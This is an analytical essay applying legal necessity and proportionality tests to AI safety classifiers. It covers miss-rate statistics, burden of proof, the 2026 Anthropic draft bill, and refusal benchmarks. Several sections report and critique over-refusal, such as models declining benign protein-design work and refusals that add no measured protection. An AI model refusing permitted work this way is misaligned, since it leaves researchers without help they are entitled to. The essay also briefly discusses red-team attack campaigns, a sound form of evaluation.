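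The majority wrote that courts should not take the requirement of equal effectiveness "to an impractical extreme". It then rejected the Hutterites' alternative, partly because in arguing for it they accepted that the risk would rise a little. The majority thought the damage could be serious, since a thief could exploit any licence without a matching photograph. But if a small rise in risk could count against the alternative at this step, it is hard to see how an alternative could be even slightly less effective and still pass.

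American employment law has a similar dispute about how effective an alternative must be. An employer may have to give up a hiring method that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), some courts have required the alternative to be "equally effective", while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has suggested "comparably effective".

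*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) addresses this legal question by estimating how far a hiring model is from the frontier, which is the lowest unfairness achievable at each level of error. If the model is far from the frontier, many less discriminatory alternatives exist, even if nobody has built one. Training enough large models to find the frontier would cost too much for most plaintiffs, so the researchers derived a formula that extrapolates from as few as seven small models. They tested it only on synthetic data. A similar method for safety classifiers would let outsiders estimate, without building a rival classifier, whether a developer could block fewer harmless requests.

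Deciding whether an alternative comes close enough to the original measure requires judgment as well as numbers. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show that formal definitions of such an algorithm have problems when there is no fresh data for comparing models, and conclude that any definition must rely partly on a standard of reasonableness. Mougan and colleagues likewise say that deciding whether a remaining difference between two evaluations matters is a "normative judgment".

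A developer can state a tolerance in advance, for instance that an alternative counts as equally effective if it misses no more than one additional harmful request a day. B would then count as equally effective, and A would be unnecessary. The tolerance should depend on the damage a miss could do. One extra miss a day could be acceptable for phishing emails but not for usable nerve agent instructions.

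The tolerance could hide the whole balancing exercise, which the Canadian majority wanted to avoid. It held that when no alternative can reasonably achieve the aim, a court should say so and ask openly whether the benefit justifies the burden. That is good advice for AI safeguards too. A tolerance should cover differences too small to affect anyone's decision, and balancing should deal with larger ones.

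### How many tests establish a miss rate

The example assumed that the developer knows both miss rates. In practice, the developer has to estimate them by sending harmful test prompts to each classifier and counting how many get through.

Suppose a classifier catches all n prompts in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. When that chance is below 5%, the result would be surprising enough that, by convention, one can rule out a miss rate of p or higher with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. According to Srivastava, ruling out a miss rate of 10% takes 29 trials without a miss, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995.

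Drug researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that never appeared in a trial but that the drug may still cause. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers must ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. A classifier's misses can also go uncounted if whoever grades the test doesn't recognise a dangerous answer.

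A classifier whose true miss rate is exactly 0.1% has only a 5% chance of catching 3,000 prompts in a row, so a classifier needs a much lower miss rate to pass such a test reliably. One miss in 3,000 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 0.16%.

Comparing two classifiers' miss rates takes far more prompts than setting a limit for one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 1% to 0.5%. By the same calculation, distinguishing A's 0.5% miss rate from B's 0.6% would take roughly 68,000 harmful prompts per classifier. Running both on the same prompts could reduce the number, depending on how often they miss the same prompts. But a couple of hundred harmless requests would be enough to show that A blocks far more of them than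 B.

So a developer who insists on strict equality can defend A by citing a difference that hardly any test could confirm. If the developer instead sets a tolerance of half a percentage point, then under the same assumptions it could usually show with about 4,200 prompts per classifier that B's miss rate exceeds A's by no more than that. The developer must choose the tolerance before testing. Otherwise it could run a test too small to detect even a large difference and then call the classifiers equal.

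All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Researchers tend to write many versions of the same question, and a classifier that catches one will probably catch the others. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per question and ρ measures how closely the results for those versions agree. With 25 versions and a ρ of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 880 independent ones.

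Adaptive attackers violate the assumption of independence more seriously, because a skilled attacker looks at each refusal and changes the next attempt. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred prompts in one such campaign has carried out one trial, and that counting it as a hundred is the most likely way for evaluators to make their own results look better than they are. Almost no developer could run three thousand new campaigns with different experts.

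The average miss rate also may not apply to an attacker. In the invented example, 100 harmful requests a day and a 0.5% miss rate give an average of one miss every two days. If all 100 come from someone who has found a wording that Classifier A doesn't recognise, all 100 may get through. A's advantage of 0.1 requests a day would then matter very little compared with how hard each classifier is to break.

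Campaigns can still provide strong evidence if they are good at telling weak safeguards from strong ones. Suppose a team of testers would break a weak classifier 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. The team's failure would then be nine times as likely with a strong classifier as with a weak one. Kaur calculates that an ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 items to provide as much evidence when harmful outputs occur at a rate of one in a thousand. To replace the illustrative 90% with a real figure, a developer would have to measure the team's success against a system it already knows to be weak, and Kaur found that almost no developers publish this figure.

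The prompts must also resemble what the classifier will face in use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. But most of the real requests were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts match real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

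### Layered safeguards

Developers rarely depend on one safeguard. They may train the model to refuse, check requests with one classifier and answers with another, and look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Applying a least-restrictive-means test to each safeguard alone can give the wrong answer about the whole set.

If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests (again, invented numbers), together they miss 1% if their misses are unrelated, but 10% if they miss the same requests. Srivastava uses mathematical bounds because developers often don't know how often two controls fail together. Here the combined miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%, so multiplying the two rates can understate it by up to a factor of ten.

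When two filters miss the same requests, removing either one loses no protection, so each fails the necessity step as long as the other is in place. But if the developer removes both, all the harmful requests get through. The developer therefore needs one filter and should keep the less burdensome one.

A tolerance can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a developer uses ten small measures, and each stops one harmful request a day that nothing else would stop. With a tolerance of one request a day, a critic could show that any one of the ten is unnecessary, but removing all ten would let ten requests through each day. Small losses of protection add up here, just as small increases in danger do in the objection to marginal risk. The remedy is to calculate the total loss relative to the original set of measures.

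The developer can avoid both mistakes by comparing whole packages of safeguards. R and B then apply to the package, which is necessary if no other package protects as much with less burden. Burdens can also overlap. If two filters each block 5,000 harmless requests a day, together they block 5,000 when they block the same requests, and up to 10,000 when they don't.

Five safeguards that can each be on or off give 32 possible packages, and adjustable cut-offs add more. Srivastava measures what a control contributes by comparing the system with the control on and off. It makes sense to do this twice, once with the other safeguards running and once with them disabled. A filter that adds nothing today may be the only one that works after attackers learn to get past another, so its value depends on how likely that is. This is a legitimate reason to keep a backup, but it needs evidence too, because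 otherwise it would justify any number of filters.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court similarly held that the legislature could not assess the burden of limits on meetings in isolation, because people were also living under other pandemic restrictions, which made the loss of contact worse. The court gave the legislature credit for spreading restrictions across many areas of life so that no single group would bear too much.

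### Burdens that fall on different people

So far we have treated B as a single number, which works when the alternatives burden the same people in the same way, but often they don't. Suppose a developer can either block 5,000 harmless chemistry questions a day or answer them all and keep records of every user's conversations. Toxicologists would prefer the record-keeping, while a law firm that never asks about chemistry would prefer the blocking. Neither measure is less burdensome for everyone, so we can't use either one to show that the other is unnecessary.

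Alexy recognises that the necessity step assumes the choice between two measures affects no other interest. If the lighter measure harms a third interest, the case can't be decided by Pareto-optimality and the interests must be balanced. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's definition likewise requires that an alternative not place greater burdens on third parties or the general public. When some complainants argued that the legislature should have regulated workplaces and other areas more strictly instead of limiting private meetings, the court answered that this would only have moved the burden to other people.

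This rule protects bystanders, but it also makes a burdensome measure easier to defend. Counting more groups separately makes it more likely that any given alternative would leave at least one of them worse off. A developer could justify keeping a filter that blocks thousands of researchers because the replacement would be slightly slower for a few users. It would be reasonable to ignore trivial burdens, just as trivial differences in protection are ignored when a tolerance is applied, and to settle the remaining conflicts by balancing.

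Totals can mislead even when they count only one kind of burden. The 45,000 additional requests that Classifier A blocks might come from 45,000 people who each lose a minute, or from 1,000 toxicologists who each lose 45 answers a day and can't do their work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends examining how errors and burdens are distributed when comparing practicable alternatives. For a classifier, this means reporting blocked requests by profession, language and subject as well as overall. For the submission rules described earlier, Naito goes further and would set a maximum delay for each submission, with exceptions for hardship. If longer delays were needed to keep the workload manageable, Naito would use quotas or lotteries instead.

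Some burdens have no common unit. Srivastava records non-financial harms separately instead of pricing them and adding them to financial ones. Someone still has to compare the two, and Alexy offers an approximate method. He grades the interference with each interest as light, moderate or serious, with values of 1, 2 and 4. He multiplies each grade by the general importance of the interest and by the reliability of the evidence, then divides one product by the other. If the two products are equal, the legislature may decide either way.

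His example is a case about a German satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court ordered the magazine to pay 12,000 marks in damages. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded the award as a serious interference with free expression. It thought the first insult, one of a series of joking names, did moderate harm at most, so the interference outweighed the harm (4 against 2) and damages for that insult were unconstitutional. It considered the second insult seriously degrading, which made the two sides equal, so the damages for it could stand.

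Critics object that the formula provides no way to determine the grades. Alexy replies that each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which someone must defend with arguments. In the classifier example, suppose both interests have the same general importance. One might grade A's additional burden as moderate and well documented, which gives a score of 2. One might grade the additional protection as serious, because the missed requests concern weapons, but the evidence that A stops more of them is weak. With a reliability of one quarter, the protection scores 1 and the developer should choose B. If better testing raised the reliability to 1, the protection would score 4 and the developer should choose A.

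## Who must prove the case, and when the decision is reviewed

In the classifier example, the choice between A and B changed with the reliability of the evidence. When tests can't settle which measure works better, the outcome depends on who has to prove the point. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) illustrates this. Cable companies scrambled their sexual channels imperfectly, so children in homes without a subscription sometimes saw or heard parts of them. Congress told the companies to scramble the channels completely or show them only late at night, and most chose the late hours. A lighter rule already let any household ask its cable company to block a channel free of charge.

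Fewer than one household in 200 had asked for blocking. The government argued that blocking on request, the less restrictive rule, had therefore failed, but parents might not have known about it or might not have been worried. Nobody had evidence to show which explanation was right. The Court held that the government had to prove the alternative ineffective, so it struck down the law. If Playboy had had to prove that blocking on request worked, it would probably have lost on the same figures.

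### Naming an alternative and answering it

Under strict scrutiny, the government loses if the evidence on a plausible alternative is unclear. World Trade Organization (WTO) members may restrict trade when this is "necessary" for certain aims, such as protecting health or public morals. If another member challenges a restriction, WTO law splits the burden of proof between the two sides.

In *Korea–Beef* (2000), the defending state still carried most of the burden. Korea made small shops choose between selling domestic and imported beef, to stop them passing off cheap imports as Korean. The WTO's Appellate Body found that Korea had not shown why inspections, record-keeping and fines would be inadequate, when it relied on them against similar frauds involving other products.

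The Appellate Body set out a clearer sequence in *US–Gambling* (2005), after Antigua and Barbuda complained about American laws against online betting. The United States first had to make a case that its laws were necessary to protect public morals. It didn't have to list every conceivable alternative and refute each one. If Antigua named an alternative, the United States would have to show that it gave too little protection or was not reasonably available, for instance because it cost too much. An earlier panel had faulted the Americans for refusing to hold talks with Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed, because talks might lead to nothing and so could not be compared with a ban. (The United States still lost part of the case, since it appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.)

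In *Brazil–Tyres* (2007), the European Communities challenged Brazil's ban on imports of retreaded tyres, which wear out sooner than new ones and add to the waste tyres where disease-carrying mosquitoes breed. The European Communities proposed better collection, landfill, incineration and recycling as alternatives. Brazil answered that it already ran a collection scheme, that some disposal methods carried health risks of their own, and that others were too expensive to use widely. The Appellate Body accepted these answers, although Brazil still lost because it exempted some of its neighbours from the ban.

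An AI developer could give the same kind of answer. If critics of a filter suggest looking for suspicious accounts instead, and the developer already does this alongside the filter, the critics would need to explain how account checks could be extended to replace the filter.

### Deference to technical judgment

European Union courts often leave complex technical assessments to the authority that made them. Mougan and colleagues say this discretion applies where a court would be no better placed to repeat the assessment in hindsight. They cite *TU München* (1991), in which a German university imported a Japanese electron microscope. EU law exempted scientific instruments from customs duty if no European equivalent existed, and the European Commission decided that the microscope had an equivalent.

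The EU's Court of Justice agreed that the Commission needs "a power of appraisal" in such matters, but declared the decision invalid because of how the Commission had reached it. The court did not settle the technical question. Nothing showed that the Commission's experts understood the fields in which the university would use the microscope. The university had also had no proper chance to comment, and the Commission had given inadequate reasons.

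*Gauweiler* (2015) applied this approach to a much larger decision, the European Central Bank's plan to buy the bonds of struggling euro countries. The court checked only that the bank had made no manifest error, had examined the matter carefully and impartially, and had given adequate reasons, and it upheld the plan. It did the same for another bond programme in *Weiss* (2018). In 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow *Weiss* because the bank had not shown that it had weighed the side effects of its purchases, for example on savers and house prices. The dispute subsided after the bank handed over documents recording its reasoning.

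This kind of deference would suit an AI regulator with its own experts better than a developer. A developer may know more, but it has a financial interest in the answer. It may prefer a broad filter to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or a narrow one to win customers.

### When the developer holds the evidence

The WTO sequence fits AI safety measures best, with one change. A toxicologist whose questions a chatbot blocks can suggest a narrower filter but has no way to measure how many dangerous requests it would miss. The developer has the filter, the records of blocked requests and the results of its own testers' attacks. The toxicologist should therefore only have to describe a workable alternative and give some reason to take it seriously, such as a competitor's use of it. The developer should then have to test it or explain why testing would be pointless. If it does neither, whoever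 decides the dispute should assume the alternative works.

Some of the evidence, such as a list of wordings the filter misses, would help attackers. An outside evaluator could examine that evidence in confidence and report only the comparison.

When a government restricts an AI developer, the developer has most of the evidence. Employers are in a similar position under British workplace safety law, which requires them to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Under a 1974 statute, an employer facing prosecution must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Court of Appeal upheld this rule in 2002, partly because the employer will know the relevant facts. A similar rule for AI could require the regulator to state its aim and how the harm would occur, and then require the developer to show that a lighter safeguard would be enough. But this would be unfair where the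 developer doesn't have the evidence either, since no company can easily prove, for example, that criminals won't find a new use for its model.

### Precaution and the pL > C rule

The precautionary principle is meant for cases where, even after using all these methods, a decision-maker may have only weak evidence about a possible catastrophe. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle can conflict with a least-restrictive-means test. If a developer must prove that a restrictive measure is necessary and can't, the developer has to drop the measure under the test, but the precautionary principle may favour keeping it until someone shows that a less restrictive one is safe.

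EU law contains both principles. The European Commission's 2000 guidance reduces the conflict by requiring precautionary measures to be proportionate and open to review as evidence comes in. It also allows regulators to make a producer responsible for supplying that evidence. Mougan and colleagues argue that their step-by-step approach to AI evaluations fits both principles, because the balancing gives heavy weight to the need for a reliable risk estimate.

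A simple rule expresses the choice during the waiting period. Keep the heavier measure while

pL > C

where p is the chance that the lighter measure is materially weaker, L is the extra expected loss if it is, and C is the extra burden of keeping the heavier measure until the next review. "Materially" means by more than the tolerance set beforehand. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar formula for negligence in 1947, after a barge broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard and sank. In his version, the owner was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the damage.

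Suppose the developer from the earlier example now uses Classifier A and will decide in 90 days whether to switch to B. The two perform almost equally on ordinary test prompts, but nobody knows whether a skilled attacker would find B much easier to break. Classifier A blocks 45,000 more harmless requests a day than B, or 4.05 million over the 90 days. If each blocked request wastes a minute of someone's time, and that time is worth $20 an hour, C is $1.35 million.

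Let L be $20 million, an invented figure for the extra damage from fraud and hacking over those 90 days if B turns out to be much weaker. If p is 10%, pL is $2 million and the developer should keep A. If expert testers then fail to break B and the developer lowers p to 2%, pL falls to $400,000 and the developer should switch to B.

The break-even value of p is C divided by L, and it falls quickly as the possible loss grows:

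| Extra expected loss, L | Keep Classifier A if p is above |
|---|---|
| $20 million | about 1 in 15 |
| $10 billion | about 1 in 7,400 |
| $10 trillion | about 1 in 7.4 million |

The middle row could represent a one-in-a-thousand extra chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. No practical amount of testing would make a careful person 99.99% sure that B is as hard to break as A, so the developer would keep A indefinitely. With the loss in the last row, even shutting down the chatbot could pass the test. A 1-in-10,000 chance that any less restrictive measure would be materially weaker would justify a 90-day shutdown that cost $1 billion. Someone who assigns an unlimited loss to human extinction can justify any restriction, as long as p is above zero.

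### Limits on a very large L

An intervention's burdens can include catastrophes too. A filter that slows vaccine research might make the next pandemic worse, and a pessimistic enough estimate of that effect would rule out any filter. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected on these grounds to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which seem to forbid both acting and not acting. His objection doesn't show that the two risks are equally large. But a developer who includes remote disasters in L has to include them in C as well, and the answer will then often depend on two guesses.

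An evidence threshold excludes some of these guesses. The developer could count a loss only if it could name the actor and the path to harm, and cite a test or past event suggesting that the lighter measure would make that path easier. But a new danger has no track record. A model might gain an ability that nobody has tested for, and a strict threshold would then delay the safeguard until after the first accident.

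The standard of evidence could reasonably rise with time. A plausible path to harm could justify a restrictive measure for the first 90 days, while an extension would require test results. Anthropic's temporary block on biology requests to Claude Fable 5, covered in the next section, could for example start under the lower standard.

If the expected loss and the burden both build up at a steady daily rate, the length of the first period doesn't affect the break-even value of p, because doubling the period doubles both sides of the inequality. A shorter period still limits how long a wrong decision lasts and gives the developer a deadline for finding out whether it was wrong. The calculation is different when the lighter option can't be undone, as with publishing a model's weights, because most of the loss could come after the review.

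Deadlines don't accomplish much if renewal is automatic. In 2001 the U.S. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act, its main surveillance law after the September 11 attacks, to expire at the end of 2005. It repeatedly renewed one of the most disputed powers, over business records, before letting it lapse in 2020. A better default is for the more restrictive measure to end unless its defender produces new evidence. For dangerous subjects, the less restrictive measure should replace it, so that a missed deadline doesn't leave users without a safeguard.

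Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a state may act provisionally when the science is insufficient, but it must seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. Japan failed to meet these requirements in a case that the United States won in 1999. To keep out the codling moth, Japan made exporters prove that their pest treatment worked on each variety of a fruit, even after they had proved it on another. The Appellate Body found that Japan had not collected evidence on whether the differences between varieties mattered, even though it had had years to do so and the information was fairly easy to get.

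Japan's position resembles that of a developer who keeps Classifier A because B might be easier to break, but never hires anyone to try breaking it. p stays at 10% only because the developer has done nothing to reduce it. A duty to test the most promising alternative before each renewal would address this. If a test would cost more than the burden it might remove, the developer could present figures showing that.

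### The October 2026 bill

Lawmakers face the same choices when they decide how a government may stop an AI model. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the U.S. Congress. The draft put nearly all of the burden on the government. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), officials could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

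Under the bill Hashim (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to petition a federal court. The department would need its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This review would be much stricter than the European approach, in which judges would look for manifest errors and careless procedure.

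Much of the government's evidence would come from evaluators whom the developer could pay, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. If he is right, the government would have to meet a high standard of proof with evidence from evaluators who have a commercial reason not to be thorough.

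Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode raised another objection. The draft required the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. In terms of the rule above, the court would have to weigh C but not pL. The threshold partly addresses this objection, since the court must already have found a risk of mass casualties or huge losses. But a risk to 51 people and a risk to a million would both meet the threshold, and only the second might justify closing a service that hospitals use.

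The requirement that the risk be imminent is harder to defend. Someone who gets help with a biological weapon may need months to make it, so the government could struggle to call the danger imminent until it was too late to remove the help.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that a power to halt models is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it is needed. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects Cimino's comparison to urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He argues that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, so the government should block first and argue afterwards. He adds that even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary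 court order without notifying the employer.

That workplace procedure offers a compromise, because an order issued without notice expires after five days. A government could likewise use limited evidence to obtain a short block, but would have to meet a higher standard to extend it. In the meantime, the developer would have to open its test results to the court. Cimino's worry about abuse is a good reason to keep the first period short and have a judge, rather than an official, grant the order. It is a weaker reason to demand full proof on the first day, when the developer has most of the evidence.

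Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. Hashim thinks FRONTIER is stronger, mainly because it would license evaluators and make it easier to block a dangerous model, though he thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on company security and automated AI research. He also objects that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that an early version of FRONTIER would have overridden state laws for just three years. Such an expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit the question.

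Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft in early December 2026. The company had promised to rewrite the text's wording on state laws, which Cimino called "not precise enough". On 7 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the text and that his team had gone further than intended, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed.

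A week earlier, though, Amodei (2026) had published an essay asking for considerably more government power than the draft allowed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* lists "pacing the frontier of AI" among five principles for legislation. Under Amodei's proposal, according to the commentator Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an agency could stop a release, or even an internal training run, if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. The agency would follow a defined administrative process and would not have to show an imminent risk. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, which would leave states free to go further in most areas. Senate negotiators had their own draft in September, which would let the government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care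 on AI companies, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The new Congress that meets in January 2027 will have to choose among these approaches or write another.

### A written finding

A short written finding makes the decision easier to challenge, whoever carries the burden of proof. The author should date it before the measure takes effect, or within a few days in an emergency, to make it harder for a company to invent its reasons afterwards. Stating p and L as numbers or ranges also lets a later reviewer check them against what happened. Some details may have to stay confidential, but the people affected need enough information to propose an alternative.

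The template below uses the invented case of the two classifiers.

| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The actor, the harm, the path to it and the intended reduction | Stop criminals from getting help with fraud and hacking. Allow at most one more missed request a day than Classifier A |
| Alternatives considered | Each serious option, including those that users proposed | Classifier B; no classifier |
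| Evidence | The tests, their size and what they leave unknown | B's average miss rate is within the tolerance on ordinary prompts. No expert team has yet tried to break it |
| Burdens | Who bears them and how much, until the review | A blocks 45,000 more harmless requests a day, at a cost of about $1.35 million over 90 days. Security researchers lose the most |
| Reasons for rejection | Why each alternative falls short, with the estimates used | For B, a 10% chance of a $20 million loss outweighs the burden. Having no classifier fails the aim |
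| Review date | The deadline, the tests due by then and the default | Day 90, after five expert teams have attacked both classifiers. Without a renewal, the developer switches to B |
| Appeal route | Who can object, to whom, and how soon they get an answer | Any blocked user can seek an exemption or propose an alternative. Someone who did not write the finding replies within 14 days |

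## Refusals and safety classifiers

To find out whether a chatbot refuses too much, researchers send it harmless requests and count the refusals. XSTest (2023), the first test set built for this, contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench later raised the number of prompts to 80,000 and tested 32 models. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues recount in *RefusalBench* (2026) that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

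Refusing to explain how to stop a program protects nobody. In biology, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may ask nearly the same thing, so a refusal could be worth its burden. RefusalBench tests requests of this kind. It consists of 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ mainly in the protein involved. In one task, the model has to plan the design of a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target in the benign version is EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs act on. The borderline version uses a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a bacterial toxin on the U.S. government's list of tightly controlled agents. ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.)

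In May 2026 the researchers put all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. AI judges sorted the answers, and no company's model judged another model from the same company. An answer counted as a strict refusal if the model declined the task or deflected it. Strict refusals made up 30.2% of all responses, including 20.0% on benign prompts, 33.6% on borderline ones and 41.8% on dual-use ones. The models differed enormously:

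| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

### Refusals that added no measured protection

GPT-5.5 refused work on human proteins more often than the same work on dangerous bacteria and viruses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 did too, but only by about a percentage point. If the aim is to withhold help with pathogens, this pattern of refusals does not match the risk, and many of the refusals of benign work are probably unnecessary.

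The two Claude models allow a closer comparison because Anthropic made both. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, as well as all 15 prompts in a separate set that asked for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose. But Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.5. On these tests, the earlier model was an equally effective and much less burdensome alternative.

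Anthropic could answer that Opus 4.7 needed a stricter filter because it was more capable, or that the stricter filter holds up better against people who disguise their requests. Weidener and colleagues didn't test disguised requests. Under the burden of proof suggested earlier, Anthropic would have to produce that evidence.

The refusals also suggest where a narrower filter could start. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. Almost all of the models' refusals carried the same policy reason, which suggests that the filter applies general rules. Being stricter about design than prediction makes sense when the protein comes from a pathogen, but the benefit is less clear for a human protein.

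Grok 4.20 looks best by the researchers' main score, which is the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate. It scored 0.79, against 0.67 for Opus 4.5, 0.23 for Opus 4.7 and 0.04 for Kimi K2.6, which refuses nearly everything. Grok also refused all 15 of the clearly harmful prompts. It would have ranked seventh if models were ranked by how often they refuse.

However, the score counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, and some may not be. A protein that binds to a toxin could become an antidote, and the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether these refusals were warranted. If many were unwarranted, a model that refuses 100% of dual-use prompts is over-refusing, but if they were warranted, Grok failed to refuse almost a fifth of the prompts it should have refused.

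RefusalBench's 15 clearly harmful prompts are also too few to settle the question. By the earlier miss-rate calculation, a model that refuses all 15 could still miss up to about 18% of such requests, even if the prompts are independent. Repeating each prompt five times adds little. RefusalBench therefore gives good evidence of the burden refusals impose, but much weaker evidence of the protection they provide.

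### Why the correlation doesn't prove a trade-off

Developers sometimes defend over-refusal as an unavoidable result of making models safe. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides the best recent support for this view. It uses new test prompts written by an AI system, because models may have seen older ones during training. The system based the harmful prompts on a database of real AI incidents and the harmless ones on Wikipedia material close to sensitive subjects. Human reviewers checked a sample of each.

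The models that handled harmful prompts most safely usually also refused the most harmless prompts. The published scores for 14 models give a rank correlation of about 0.79, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Deniz and colleagues conclude that harmful and harmless prompts look too similar for current training methods to separate.

But if the trade-off were forced, no model could beat another on both counts. Several do:

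| Model | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-120B | 99.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2% | 96.8% |
| Phi-4 | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 96.1% |

Claude 4.5 was safer than Phi-4 and also answered more harmless questions. GPT-120B was as safe as Claude 3.5 but refused less than half as many harmless questions. Eight of the 14 models scored worse than some other model on both safety and harmless refusals, so they are not on the burden-efficiency frontier.

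The correlation between safety and unhelpfulness can arise because developers differ in how cautious they are. A model looks safer and less helpful the more it refuses, so models that range from refusing almost nothing to refusing almost everything will show a strong correlation even if every developer could have done better on both. A developer that only moves the cut-off of an existing classifier does face a trade-off between refusing harmless requests and allowing harmful ones. Better training data, or a better classifier, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

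These comparisons can't show that Claude 3.5's developer could have matched GPT-120B at the time, because the methods may not have existed yet. They also depend on what "safe" means. Deniz and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.016) between their safety ranking and that of an older benchmark. The older benchmark averaged scores for refusing harmful requests with scores for avoiding harmful language, and a model can do well on the second by giving a dangerous answer politely. Two models can be called equally safe only if the test measures the harm in the stated aim.

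### Lighter responses than refusal

A developer that has identified a risky request doesn't have to refuse it. For the person asking, the main responses run roughly from heaviest to lightest:

1. Full refusal: the user gets no answer.
2. Fallback: a less capable model answers instead.
3. Partial answer: the model explains the general idea but leaves out the steps that would help someone cause harm. OpenAI calls its version of this "safe completions" and began training models to give them with GPT-5 in 2025.
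4. Answer with a warning.
5. Answer with later review: the user gets the full answer, and the provider checks afterwards for signs of misuse.

The order of the middle options depends on the user. A student may be happy with an outline, while a chemist who needs exact quantities would rather have a full answer from a weaker model.

Whether sending a flagged request to a weaker model protects as well as refusing it depends on what the weaker model can do. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's apps normally send it to a Claude Opus model, which is already available to the public. An attacker gets nothing from this fallback that they couldn't get by asking Opus directly. A full refusal would therefore burden users more while adding almost no protection, so it would fail the necessity step. If Opus's own answer is dangerous, Opus needs a better safeguard.

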